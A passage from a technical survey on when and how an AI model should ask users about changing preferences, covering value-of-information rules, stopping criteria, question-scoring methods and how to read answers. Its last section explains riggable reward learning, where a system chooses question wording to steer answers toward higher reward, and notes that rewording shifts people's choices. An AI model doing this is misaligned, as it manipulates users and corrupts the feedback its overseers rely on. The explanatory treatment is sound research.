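An alarm that is right only 30% of the time can still justify a question. Whether it does depends on the value of information, which is the expected improvement in later decisions from learning the answer. Suppose a reply in the wrong style costs the user 1 unit, a question costs 0.5, and one answer settles which style the user now wants. If $p$ is the chance that the user's preference has changed, and the answer will guide $n$ replies, the assistant should ask when

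$$n \times p \times 1 > 0.5$$

When there is a 5% chance that the user's preferences have changed, the assistant should ask only if it expects to use the answer more than ten times. After an alarm that raises the chance to 30%, two uses are enough. A week without an alarm lowers the chance to about 1%, and the question is then worth asking only if the assistant expects to use the answer more than 40 times.

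The formula holds when the chance of a change, $p$, is at most one half. Above that, an assistant that doesn't ask would do better to switch styles than to keep the old one, so a question helps only if switching would be a mistake. The saving per reply is therefore the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$. In the earlier example, two alarms in successive weeks raised the chance of a change to 77%, so a question would save 0.23 per reply, and its answer would have to be used three times to justify asking. A question is most useful when two actions look equally good, and has no value if no answer would change what the system does.

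A single answer rarely establishes whether a user's preference has changed. Suppose the user picks the style they prefer 88% of the time. If the assistant starts with a 30% chance that the user now prefers short replies, that chance rises to 76% when the user picks the short reply and falls to 6% when they pick the detailed one. On average, the question cuts the error rate from 0.30 to 0.12, so it is worthwhile if the answer guides at least three replies, compared with two if answers were always reliable. If the starting chance is 5%, picking the short reply raises it only to 28%, and the assistant would keep writing long replies whatever the user picked. A single question then has no value, however many replies follow. Two questions can still have value. If the assistant asks again only when the user picks the short reply, and switches only when the user picks it twice, the plan becomes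 worthwhile after 24 replies. An assistant that evaluates one question at a time would never ask the first one.

The user's answer also helps only with replies made before the preference changes again. If one reply a week depends on the preference, and the preference has a 5% chance of changing each week, there must be 14 such replies to come for ten of them, on average, to fall before the next change.

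### Stopping rules for users who do not change

Most published triggers assume that the user's preferences are fixed, so they mainly determine when to stop asking. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, studied a robot that learns how much a person cares about features such as speed and distance from obstacles. Before each question $Q$, the robot computes the information gain $I(z;a\mid Q)$, the number of bits by which it expects the answer $a$ to reduce its uncertainty about the person's weights $z$. It subtracts the cost of the question, $c(Q)$, and stops when even the best question has a negative balance:

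$$\max_Q\,\big[\,I(z;a\mid Q)-c(Q)\,\big]<0$$

Bıyık and colleagues prove that the model should stop asking when no single question is worth its cost. On average, an answer adds no more information after other answers than it would have added before them, so no list of further questions would be worth its total cost either.

The proof compares stopping with asking a fixed list of questions regardless of the answers. It doesn't cover plans that depend on the answers, which matter when changes are rare. With the 5% chance of change and the user who answers correctly 88% of the time, one answer yields 0.10 bits, so if a question costs 0.11 bits, the model stops under the rule. But the user has a 16% chance of picking the short reply, which would make a second question worth 0.39 bits. Asking once, and again only after that reply, yields an average of 0.16 bits for an expected cost of 0.13, so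 it is better than stopping.

The rule also requires the designer to express the user's time in bits. In simulations, Bıyık and colleagues used a cost that was lower for pairs of movements differing mainly in one feature, assuming that people find such pairs easier to interpret. They calibrated its constant by finding where learning levelled off for 100 simulated users, then tested the rule on 100 new ones. In all four environments, it stopped close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest. The calibration used the simulated users' true weights, which a deployed system doesn't have. Bits are also an imperfect measure of value, because a bit about a preference that never affects the assistant's choices counts as much as a bit about length.

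*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* uses the same stopping rule and also shows that a robot gains the most information by collecting a person's demonstrations before it starts asking questions. By the same reasoning, an assistant should use the evidence it already has before it interrupts the user.

### Asking only above an uncertainty threshold

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, set a threshold on uncertainty and prove a limit on how many questions it allows. Their system scores replies with a weighted sum of $d$ features. In each round it draws one reply at random and picks another that might be much better. It then asks the user to compare them only if

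$$\sqrt{(\phi_1-\phi_2)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi_1-\phi_2)}>\Gamma$$

where $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are the features of the two replies. The left side is the Hessian-based uncertainty formula from earlier, applied to the difference between the replies, with $\Sigma$ as the Hessian. If it is below the threshold $\Gamma$, the system shows the replies without asking and leaves its model alone.

With a suitable threshold, the system asks at most on the order of $d^2/\Delta^2$ questions in total, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in reward between the best reply and any worse one. Halving $\Delta$ quadruples this limit. The limit doesn't depend on the number of rounds, so it is the same for a system that runs for ten years as for one that runs for a month. The system asks only about directions in which it is still uncertain, and each question reduces that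 uncertainty, so after a limited number of questions every comparison falls below the threshold. To choose the threshold, the designer has to know $\Delta$ or try several values.

Suppose there is a single feature, $\Sigma$ starts at 1, and each question adds 1 to it. The uncertainty after $n$ answers is $1/\sqrt{1+n}$, so with a threshold of 0.25 the system asks 15 questions and then stops permanently. That is ideal for a user whose preferences stay the same. But the uncertainty doesn't depend on what the answers are, so the user with the new job would get no more questions than anyone else. The guarantee that limits the number of questions also prevents the system from detecting a change, unless the designer lets $\Sigma$ shrink as old labels age.

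This measure of uncertainty doesn't carry over directly to a large language model, so Ji and colleagues use a simpler signal, the difference between the two predicted rewards. If the difference is below 1.5, which means the model assigns its higher-scoring response less than an 82% chance of being preferred, the system asks for a label. Otherwise it trains on the label the model predicts. (One formula in the paper reverses the inequality, but the text and the experimental results both match the rule given here.) On a dataset of 62,000 pairs, a threshold of 1.0 led to about 16,000 questions, and 1.8 led to 43,000.

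The difference in predicted rewards is small both when the user finds the choice close and when the model has little evidence. A user who is indifferent between two styles would therefore keep getting questions about them. For a user whose preferences have changed, failing to ask is the worse error. In the earlier example, the model's predicted difference was 1.63 after ten choices of the detailed reply, just above the threshold. The system would therefore skip the question, record "detailed" as the user's choice, and train on it, which strengthens the outdated estimate.

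### The value of asking in the middle of a task

A system can be very uncertain about a user and still have no reason to ask, because the uncertainty doesn't affect what it is about to do. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, built a trigger on this point for a simulated self-driving car. They first trained the car for many kinds of passenger, who differed in their preferred speed, lane and following distance. During a drive, the car keeps a posterior over the kinds of passenger it might be carrying. At each step it considers asking which of two manoeuvres the passenger prefers, and computes

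$$\sum_{a}P(a)\,\max_{m}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(m,z)\mid a\big]\;-\;\max_{m}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(m,z)\big]$$

where $V(m,z)$ is the value of manoeuvre $m$ to a passenger of kind $z$ and $a$ is the answer. This is the expected value of the best manoeuvre after the answer, minus the value of the best one without it. If any question exceeds a threshold, the car asks the most valuable one. (The formula printed in the paper takes the maximum separately for each kind of passenger before averaging, which would give every question a value of zero. The accompanying explanation matches the version above.)

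Suppose the car comes up behind a slower one, and the passenger is equally likely to be impatient or cautious. Overtaking is worth 10 to an impatient passenger and 2 to a cautious one, while slowing down is worth 4 and 8. Without asking, either manoeuvre has an expected value of 6. If the car asks and the answer reveals the passenger's type, the expected value is 9, so the question is worth 3. A minute later the road is clear and both types want the car to carry on. A question is now worth nothing, even if the car hasn't asked and is as uncertain about the passenger as before.

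In a study with 22 people, the car asked 8.24 questions on average with the value-based trigger, compared with 10.33 with a trigger that fired whenever uncertainty was high. With the uncertainty trigger, the car asked the same question at consecutive steps 8.51 times on average, which never happened with the value-based trigger. Participants also agreed more strongly that the car with the value-based trigger asked at important moments, with a mean score of 5.32 out of 7 compared with 4.00. These differences don't come from timing alone, because the two versions also chose their questions differently. Myers and colleagues asked participants to be consistent, so the study doesn't show how the trigger handles a passenger whose preferences change.

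Myers and colleagues adjust the threshold until the car asks as many questions as they want, rather than estimating how much a question burdens the passenger. The calculation ignores later drives and assumes that the car will ask nothing more on the current one. It also assumes that the passenger will answer at once, which may be unrealistic at a busy junction.

### Counting later uses

The practice of counting later uses is nearly 20 years old. Kapoor and Horvitz, in *Principles of Lifelong Learning for Predictive User Modeling*, applied it to BusyBody, a Microsoft program that learned from a person's computer activity whether they were too busy to see an alert. The program occasionally asked whether they were busy, which was itself an interruption. It asked when

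$$k\,(V_{\text{new}}-V)-C\;\ge\;0$$

where $V$ is the program's average benefit per alert, $V_{\text{new}}$ is the benefit it expects after one more label, $k$ is the number of future alerts to consider, and $C$ is the expected cost of the interruption. To estimate $V_{\text{new}}$, the program retrained its model once for each possible answer and weighted the results by how likely each answer was.

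The cost in this rule depends on when the question is asked. Kapoor and Horvitz assumed that a question costs 8 if the user is busy and 1 if the user is free. A label that improves each alert by 0.1 then has to improve 80 alerts to make up for interrupting a busy user, but only ten if the user is free, so it is often better to wait for a quiet moment. In simulations on recorded data from two users, this rule produced a net benefit, while asking whenever the model was uncertain produced a net loss.

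Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, extend the principle to agents that book travel, shop and schedule meetings for the same person over a long period. They give the example of a seat preference that costs 0.15 to ask about and improves each flight booking by 0.05. An agent that considers only the current booking will never ask, however often the user flies, because each booking on its own shows a loss of 0.10. Four bookings would gain 0.20. Their method, Active Preference Acquisition (APA), scores an unknown preference $m$ by its expected gains over all future tasks:

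$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=t+1}^{T}\Delta U_k(m)\Big]-C(m)$$

Here $\Delta U_k(m)$ is the improvement in task $k$ from knowing the preference, and $C(m)$ combines the effort of answering with the risk of disclosing personal information. APA estimates the score as follows:

1. A language model picks up to ten unknown preferences from a fixed catalogue, and estimates how often each type of task will come up.
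2. For every type of task, the agent works through three sample tasks. It compares the option it would choose now with the one it would choose after each possible answer.
3. It multiplies the average improvement by the expected number of such tasks, then subtracts the cost.
4. It asks the question with the best score per unit of asking cost, recalculates the scores after the answer, and continues until no score is positive or it has used up its budget for that interaction.

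Wang and colleagues tested APA on 180 simulated users, each with 27 attributes, about half of them unknown to the agent at the start. Each user had ten tasks, and each task had an exact utility between 0 and 1. Net utility is utility minus half of the asking cost and a quarter of the disclosure risk.

| Policy | Questions per user | Task utility | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 0 | 6.289 | 6.289 |
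| Ask everything | 13.5 | 7.263 | 4.918 |
| Ask what a language model considers most important | 11.3 | 7.080 | 5.631 |
| Random questions, with APA's spending as the limit | 3.7 | 6.585 | 6.234 |
| Count gains in the current task only | 2.0 | 6.853 | 6.664 |
| APA | 3.7 | 7.109 | 6.755 |
| Perfect knowledge of the answers and future tasks | 2.1 | 7.265 | 7.058 |

Asking about everything led to better bookings but did much worse overall than never asking. Even asking a few random questions did slightly worse than asking none. These results depend on the penalties that Wang and colleagues set for effort and disclosure. If those penalties had been less than about 40% as large, asking about everything would have done better than never asking.

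APA's advantage over the rule that counts only the current task was 0.091, just short of statistical significance after correcting for multiple comparisons ($p = 0.06$). APA also had an extra opportunity to ask before the first task. But the advantage grew with the number of tasks, as the argument implies, from −0.011 with one task to 0.175 with 20. With 20 tasks, about a third of the preferences worth asking about (198 of 576) were worth it only because the answers would be used repeatedly. The current-task rule selected 10 of these 198 preferences to ask about, and APA selected 159.

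APA probably asked about too many preferences. The policy with perfect knowledge asked about only 89 and gained more. That policy also never asked about a preference before a task first needed it, so an agent may lose nothing by waiting until then, provided that it counts later uses when deciding whether to ask. Its estimate of those uses can be rough. When Wang and colleagues replaced the language model's forecast with the assumption that all types of task were equally common, net utility was 6.760 instead of 6.755. They suggest that the regular mix of tasks in their benchmark may explain this.

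The simulated users never change their minds, so every answer stays correct for all remaining tasks. Real users' preferences can change, so an answer that improves each use by 0.05 and costs 0.15 is worth getting only if it stays correct for more than three uses. If the preference has a 40% chance of changing between one use and the next, the answer lasts for 2.5 uses on average. The average gain is then 0.125, which is less than the cost of the question. When a user's preferences change often, questions are needed more often, but each answer is useful for less time.

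### When a trigger is only a timetable

A trigger can seem to respond to the user and still produce a fixed schedule. Suppose a system tracks a preference with a linear Gaussian model, as in the earlier example of noisy readings. The variance is 0.5 after an answer, drift adds 0.1 a week, and the system asks again when the variance reaches 1.0. An answer with noise variance 1 brings it back to 0.5. Even a surprising answer changes only the mean, not the variance, so the system asks every five weeks whatever the user says.

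If a system schedules questions by the value of information instead of the variance, their dates also depend on the mean. Suppose the estimate is the detailed reply's reward minus the short one's, with a variance of 1.0. If the estimate is 0, a question improves the next reply by 0.28 on average, because the answer could easily change which style is better. If the estimate is 2, the improvement is only 0.0005. The system would question a user with an estimate of 0 often and a user with an estimate of 2 hardly ever. It would do better than a timetable shared by all users, even without detecting any change in their preferences.

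The user's behaviour between questions also changes when the system asks. Suppose each week of ordinary use gives the system as much information as a reading with noise variance 4. The variance of the system's estimate then never rises above 0.68, so it doesn't need to ask. If the user goes away for five weeks, that variance passes 1.0 and the system asks when they return. The timing still depends on the amount of use, not on what the user did.

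Surprise itself matters if the model allows abrupt changes. In the earlier model with two states and a 5% chance of a switch, the chance that the user prefers brevity is about 1% after they choose the detailed reply and 31% after they choose the short one. A follow-up question that settled which they prefer would be worth asking if its answer would be used at least 50 times in the first case, or twice in the second, so the user's choice largely determines when to ask next. Surprise is also useful if drift is gradual but its speed is unknown, since several large errors suggest that the user is changing faster than the model assumed.

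| | No evidence between questions | Informative behaviour between questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual drift at a known speed | A timetable | A timetable that allows for how much the user does |
| Abrupt changes | A timetable, with follow-ups after surprising answers | Questions soon after surprising behaviour |

A divergence trigger has its full advantage only in the bottom right cell, and even there the advantage depends on the changes the detector misses. Suppose the earlier detector monitors users whose preferences change in 5% of weeks. It catches 80% of changes in the week they happen and raises false alarms in 10% of other weeks. One reply a week depends on the preference, and, as before, a wrong reply counts as a loss of 1 and a question that settles the matter counts as a loss of 0.5.

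| Policy over 1,000 weeks | Questions | Wrong replies | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question every five weeks | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Trigger, if later false alarms reveal the missed changes | 135 | 100 | 168 |
| Trigger, if missed changes stay hidden until the next change | 135 | 200 | 268 |
| The same trigger and hidden changes, plus a question every ten weeks | 235 | 45 | 163 |

The timetable with the lowest cost has a question every five weeks. The trigger costs 16% less than that if a question prompted by a later false alarm uncovers the change it missed, which takes ten weeks on average. If those questions concern other preferences, the missed change lasts 20 weeks on average, and the trigger costs a third more than the timetable. Adding a few scheduled questions to the trigger removes most of that extra cost.

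### What questions cost the user

All these rules need a number for the burden a question puts on the user, and researchers have usually assumed one. The break-even number of uses is proportional to that burden. If it were 0.1 instead of 0.5, one use would be enough to justify a question after an alarm, instead of two.

The best direct evidence comes from *Experience Sampling for Building Predictive User Models* (Kapoor and Horvitz, 2008), which tested versions of BusyBody on the work computers of 37 colleagues for two weeks. Two of the versions assumed that interrupting a busy person cost $2 and interrupting a free one cost $1. Depending on the version, people received an average of 4.65 to 21.35 questions a day and rated the program's annoyance between 4.9 and 7.4 out of 10. The group with the fewest questions was the least annoyed. All groups also received two random questions an hour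 for testing, perhaps 16 in a working day, so even the lowest rating reflects frequent interruption.

Of the 36 people who completed the survey, 24 would have preferred the program to ask questions only during a short training phase, which is a problem for any system that needs to notice later changes. In the group that was asked the fewest questions, only five out of ten wanted this limit. Still, 22 of the 36 thought the training would be worth the effort if it led to fewer interruptions. One participant reported that the same question was more annoying on stressful days. A system that treats every question as equally annoying can't account for this, but one that can tell when the user is busy could account for some of it.

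Better memory could spare users repeated questions. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants learn how people want to be helped, including when to ask for confirmation and how to request missing information. Four simulated users each had 99 sessions with an assistant over four months and reacted to its behaviour. Afterwards, assistants without memory chose the user's preferred setting 49.6% of the time, barely above the 45.2% expected from guessing. Keeping notes in a file raised this to 59.2%, but three systems that search stored conversations stayed at about 50%. Each user also had five preferences that changed during the four months. Assistants without memory chose correctly both before and after the change in 11.2% of these cases, and those with a file did so in 25.4%.

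The searching systems often failed because they didn't find what the user had told them. In a sample of 334 decisions, a relevant preference reached the assistant only seven times. When Li and colleagues gave them the correct preference directly, the assistants chose the right setting almost every time. An answer that the system fails to retrieve has no value, so the basic rule should count only the times the system will apply the answer. If it finds the answer half the time, a question that needed ten occasions to be worth asking needs 20, and the user may have to answer it again.

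The benchmark results also suggest that how much a user minds being asked a question is itself a preference. A user might want the assistant to act alone at work but check before messaging their family. In 18 of 56 cases, a simulated user wanted different treatment at work and in private life.

Fatigue makes each further question more of a burden and can also make the answers less accurate. Bıyık and colleagues note that the cost term in their stopping rule could rise with the number of similar questions a person has already seen, though their experiments don't measure how fast. The loss of accuracy may matter more. If there is a 30% chance that a user's preferences have changed, and the user answers correctly 88% of the time, a question is worth asking when its answer will be used at least three times. If tiredness lowers accuracy to 75%, the answer has to be used at least 11 times.

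Questions also carry a privacy risk, because an answer can expose the user even if giving it takes no effort. When Wang and colleagues asked a language model to pick the facts most worth knowing, it collected every personal detail that had no effect on any task. APA collected none of them, since a detail that never changes a decision provides no benefit to justify asking for it. In a run without APA's penalty for disclosure risk, the risk from what users revealed rose from 0.058 to 0.092, while total task utility changed by only 0.007.

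## Choosing the question and reading the answer

Once a system has decided that asking is worthwhile, it has to choose a question. The assistant in the running example could show the user two replies that differ in length, tone or layout, but for many such pairs, the user's choice would provide no useful information. A typical system scores a large set of candidate questions and asks the one with the highest score, so a badly designed score can lead it to ask only uninformative questions.

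### Three ways to score a question

Information gain, which served as a stopping rule in the previous section, can also rank questions. If $a$ is the answer to question $Q$ and $z$ is the user's latent state,

$$I(z;a\mid Q)=H(a\mid Q)-\mathbb{E}_z\big[H(a\mid z,Q)\big]$$

This is the system's epistemic uncertainty about the answer, which is its total uncertainty minus the randomness in the user's choice. The best question is therefore one that the user can easily answer but whose answer is hard for the system to predict.

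Volume removal measures how much of the posterior an answer rules out. When the user answers, each possible state keeps a share of its probability equal to the chance it gave to that answer. The score is the expected loss, before the system rescales what remains:

$$V(Q)=1-\sum_a P(a\mid Q)^2$$

Ensemble disagreement, the method of Christiano and colleagues, needs no explicit posterior. Each of $K$ reward models predicts a probability $p_k$ that the user picks the first option, and the score is the variance of those predictions:

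$$D(Q)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(p_k-\bar p)^2$$

Suppose the system has two equally likely hypotheses about the user. Each row of the table is a pair of replies it could show.

| Chance of picking the first reply under each hypothesis | Volume removal | Ensemble disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.53 bits |
| 50% and 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% and 70% | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.03 bits |
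| 99% and 79% | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.09 bits |

The system can't predict the answer to either of the first two questions. With the 90% and 10% pair, the user's choice raises one hypothesis from 50% to 90%. With the 50% and 50% pair, both hypotheses stay at 50% whatever the user picks. Volume removal gives the two questions the same score. For a choice between two replies, it always favours the question whose answer is hardest to predict, which is a mistake when the answer is hard to predict because the user is choosing at random.

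*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* proves that no question scores higher on volume removal than one that shows the same option twice. That question gets the lowest possible score on information gain.

Ensemble disagreement also avoids the useless question, but it scores the last two pairs equally, although one yields about three times as much information as the other. In the more informative pair, one hypothesis gives the user a 99% chance of picking the first reply. If the user picks the second instead, the probability of the other hypothesis rises to 95%. Variance doesn't reflect how strong such evidence is.

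### Separating the old preference from a new one

Suppose an alarm has raised to 30% the chance that the user now wants short replies, and that the user picks the reply they prefer 88% of the time. Asking the user to choose between a detailed reply and a short one then yields 0.40 bits of information. Suppose the assistant also never learned whether the user liked detailed replies with or without worked examples. Asking the user to choose between a detailed reply with examples and one without yields 0.33 bits, if a user who wants brevity would choose between them at random.

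The scores are close, but the answer about worked examples contains no information about whether the user's preferences have changed. Before the alarm, when the chance of a change was 5%, the question about worked examples would have scored 0.45 bits and the question about length only 0.10. A system that maximises total information gain would keep refining the old preference until the chance of a change reached about 24%. When an alarm prompts the question, the system should count only the information about the change.

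Dubey, De Peuter and colleagues (2026), in *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, separate these two kinds of information. Their system helps a person choose among designs, such as chemical processes that differ in profit, emissions and toxicity. It assumes that the person's choices come from several archetypes, each with its own way of trading off the objectives. The score for a question between archetypes is

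$$A_{\text{between}}=H(\bar p)-\sum_k \eta_k H(p_k)$$

where $p_k$ is the chance that archetype $k$ picks the first option, $\eta_k$ is the archetype's share of the person's choices, and $\bar p$ is the average of the $p_k$ weighted by those shares. The score for a question within archetype $c$ is

$$A_{\text{within}}=H(\bar p_c)-\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H(p_w)\big]$$

where $w$ is a possible set of trade-off weights for that archetype and $\bar p_c$ is the average prediction over those weights. A hybrid score, $\lambda A_{\text{between}}+(1-\lambda)A_{\text{within}}$, combines the two.

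Dubey and colleagues compared the scores on a simulated user who tended to keep the same archetype from one question to the next. Questions between archetypes reduced the error in the estimated archetypes quickly at first, then more slowly. Questions within archetypes reduced it more slowly and less steadily. The hybrid had the lowest final error. This suggests first asking whether the user still wants detail, and only then asking what kind.

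Dubey and colleagues ran their experiments with simulated users and leave models of changing preferences to future work. Their system assigns each choice to an archetype independently, so it learns how often each archetype applies but doesn't track which one applies now. To use the score for a suspected change, a designer would have to replace the shares $\eta_k$ with the current probability of each state the user might be in, old or new.

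The user's preferences may have changed in one of several ways. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the user still wants detail, a 15% chance that they now want brevity and a 15% chance that they now want tables. Suppose also that a user who is shown the kind of reply they want picks it 88% of the time. Comparing a detailed reply with a short one then yields 0.27 bits of information about what the user wants, if a user who wants tables would choose at random. Showing all three replies gives the user one more to read but yields 0.66 bits, more than twice as much, if wrong picks are split evenly between the other two.

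All these scores depend on the hypotheses the system includes. An ensemble trained only on old labels may score the question about length near zero, but adding a model fitted only to recent labels would restore some disagreement.

### Informative questions that do not affect behaviour

Another objection to information gain is that it can favour questions irrelevant to what the system is doing. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot learning to pick up blocks. The most informative question for its reward model is about not harming people, but after the overseer answers it, the robot still can't pick up a block.

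Hu and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simulated agent crossing a square to reach a goal. The questions with the highest ensemble disagreement mostly showed movements that the agent no longer made. So they chose pairs at random from the agent's most recent runs, usually the last ten, and trained more heavily on recent experience. Given the same number of labels on six simulated walking, running and standing tasks, this method clearly outperformed two existing ones that chose questions by disagreement among three reward networks. It also did well on three robot-arm tasks. The results got worse when 20% or 50% of the questions came from the agent's whole history.

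That advice is risky for an assistant whose user's preferences may have changed. Hu and colleagues used a scripted overseer with fixed preferences, so queries about old behaviour would have revealed nothing new. An assistant that doesn't currently write tables, and asks only about the kinds of reply it now writes, would never discover that its user has started to like them.

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, make a related criticism. Information gain rewards a system for pinning down every parameter of the reward function, but many parameters barely affect behaviour, and different parameters can produce the same behaviour. They propose scoring a question by how similarly the remaining candidates would behave after the answer:

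$$\sum_a P(a\mid Q)\;\mathbb{E}_{z,z'\sim p(z\mid a,Q)}\big[f(z,z')\big]$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are two states drawn from the posterior after answer $a$, and $f$ is high if they lead to similar behaviour. The designer chooses $f$, which might measure whether the two states rank a set of replies in the same order. Ellis and colleagues show that information gain is a special case.

Suppose the assistant doesn't know whether its user prefers long or short replies, or which of two citation styles they prefer. Length determines which reply is better in 90% of cases, and citation style in the other 10%. Asking about either preference yields 0.53 bits of information. Before the assistant asks anything, two possible states of the user's preferences, drawn at random from its beliefs, would lead to different choices of reply half the time. Asking about length reduces that to 21%, while asking about citations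 reduces it only to 47%.

In experiments with simulated answers, Ellis and colleagues trained reward models in one setting and tested them in another. In one experiment, simulated people compared replies on a veterinary forum, and the learned reward was then used to predict their preferences on a philosophy forum. In another, a reward learned for a feeding task was tested on a different robot arm. The new criterion beat information gain by up to 85% across these two experiments and a third on synthetic data.

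For users whose preferences change, this response to the objection works better than restricting questions to recent behaviour. The designer can include replies with tables in the set on which $f$ compares two states, even if the assistant hasn't written a table for a year. A question about tables then scores well if the user's answer could change what the assistant writes next.

### Questions that people can answer

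Suppose a self-driving car has narrowed its passenger's preferred merging speed to between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Asking whether 24.9 or 25.1 is better would halve the range if people could answer accurately, but nobody can tell the two apart. If the model of the user's answers is realistic, information gain gives this question a low score because the user would be unsure which speed is better.

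*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* tested this with 15 people in two simulations and 12 people with a real robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 chosen by volume removal, in random order. In all three settings, participants rated the information-gain questions as easier. In the simulations, they were also less likely to say they couldn't tell the options apart, and they preferred the behaviour learned from the information-gain questions.

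An "About Equal" button helps too. The same paper models it with a parameter $\delta$, the smallest difference the user notices:

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\delta-(r_A-r_B)}},\qquad P(\text{equal})=(e^{2\delta}-1)\,P(A)\,P(B)$$

With $\delta=1$, a user presses the button 46% of the time when the replies are equally good, and 10% of the time when their rewards differ by 3. In simulation, the button reduced the number of wrong answers.

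A system can also tell users what to pay attention to. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, a robot starts with a person's demonstrations and identifies which features of the task it learned badly from them. It discards what it learned about those features, keeps the rest, and introduces each question by naming the features it is unsure about. An assistant could similarly tell the user with the new job that it is unsure how long its replies should be.

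In a study with 12 people, the revised starting estimate and the explanation each improved the learned reward after ten questions, and combining them helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations also made questions easier to answer and reduced workload. But the researchers gave the robot the correct list of badly taught features, which a deployed system would have to guess.

The explanation also has drawbacks. In simulation, when only one feature had been learned badly from the demonstrations, the benefit peaked after a few questions and then declined. People who attend only to length don't reveal how much accuracy they would give up for brevity. One participant was unsure how to weigh the named feature against the others.

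The robot can also misread an answer because it assumes that, after an explanation, the person ignores every feature the explanation didn't name. Suppose the assistant asks its user to focus on length, but the short reply contains a factual error. If the user picks the detailed reply because it is correct, the assistant will infer that they still like detail.

### Choosing the form of the answer

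A choice between two options can supply at most one bit of information. Other forms of feedback can supply more, but they usually take more effort. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (2026) describes a robot that learns to avoid harmful side effects, such as knocking over a vase, and chooses how to ask as well as what to ask about. It can ask the user to approve an action, rank two actions, give a correction or demonstration, and, in some versions, rate how severe the harm would be.

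The robot groups similar situations and asks more about groups where recent feedback contradicted its predictions. It then picks a feedback format by weighing the expected information and the chance of a response against the user's effort, with a bonus for formats it has rarely used. In a study with 30 people and a robot arm, the average penalty for side effects was 3.8 with this method, compared with 10.5 when the robot always asked for demonstrations. People found approvals the least work and demonstrations the most, but approvals revealed less.

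Instead of a comparison, the assistant could ask our user for a thumbs-up, an edited reply or an answer to an open question. Suppose a comparison supplies 0.4 bits of information, takes 1 unit of effort and gets an answer 80% of the time. An edit supplies 2 bits but takes 5 units of effort, and the user agrees to make one only 10% of the time. Multiplying information by the chance of an answer and dividing by effort gives 0.32 for the comparison and 0.04 for the edit. Both formats supply 0.4 bits per unit of effort, so the eightfold difference comes entirely from the response rate. The estimate for an open question should be higher if there are signs that the user has a preference that none of the assistant's hypotheses covers.

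*Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* assumes that any feedback the robot gets is accurate. This makes feedback formats easier to compare, but few people always give accurate feedback.

### What a single answer shows

An answer may reflect a lasting preference, a slip, temporary circumstances, or the wording of the question. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' answers often express no genuine preference. It cites psychological research, including Paul Slovic's 1995 work, which found that people often construct preferences on the spot, influenced by framing and context. The paper proposes judging how much signal an answer contains by how consistent the person's attitude is.

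Consistency takes many questions to measure. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a user has a real preference between two replies, in which case they pick the preferred one 88% of the time. Otherwise, they pick at random. Two matching answers to the same comparison raise the chance of a real preference only from 50% to 61%, and four raise it to 83%. Even these figures are optimistic, because users may remember their first answer and repeat it.

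The time between repeats of a question also matters. If two answers given a few minutes apart conflict, the likely causes are noise or a weak preference. If they were given three months apart, the user's preference may have changed. A system therefore needs to repeat some questions within minutes to learn how noisy the user's answers are before it can interpret conflicts between answers given months apart.

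Triggered questions also tend to arrive at unusual moments, which can bias the overall picture of what the user wants. Suppose the user is in a hurry on 20% of days, and on those days wants short replies and is five times as likely to trigger a question. Then 56% of the questions will fall on hurried days. Even if every answer is honest, together they will exaggerate how often the user wants short replies. Recording the circumstances of each answer helps, as does asking whether the preference is only for now. Asking a few questions at random times would show how large the bias is.

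The wording of a question can also change the answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that rewording the question alone moved people's choices closer to the model of human choice that the learning algorithm assumed. The size of the shift depended on the task and the model. The paper presents this as useful because the algorithm learns better from people whose answers fit its assumptions. But a system checking whether a user's preferences have changed could mistake the effect of new wording for such a change.

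Answers also depend on what people believe about the system. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) gives the example of a route that is faster but needs more skill to avoid a catastrophe. Someone who believes the agent will be perfectly competent prefers that route, and training on this preference could be disastrous if the agent is less able. In a human study, priming people with different beliefs about the agent's abilities changed their preferences. Our user might choose detailed replies to check the assistant's reasoning, then switch to short ones once they trust it. Their choices would change even though they still wanted the same thing, a correct answer.

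### When the system gains from a particular answer

A system that can predict how wording affects answers could choose the wording that produces the answer that earns it the most reward. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who will adopt whatever career a parent recommends. Banking earns a reward of 10 and medicine earns 1. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can determine the career by choosing which parent to ask.

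They call such a learning process riggable. A process is unriggable if the reward function $R$ that the system expects to learn is the same for every policy $\pi$ it could follow:

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid h]\quad\text{does not depend on }\pi$$

where $h$ is a complete record of actions and observations, including questions and answers. Suppose 70% of users say yes to "Shall I save you time?" but only 40% say yes to "Shall I leave out the explanation?" If the assistant records every yes as a preference for brevity, it can raise the average recorded preference from 40% to 70% by changing the question. A model that knew how each wording affects answers could correct for this, as long as the wording changed only the answers and not the preference itself.

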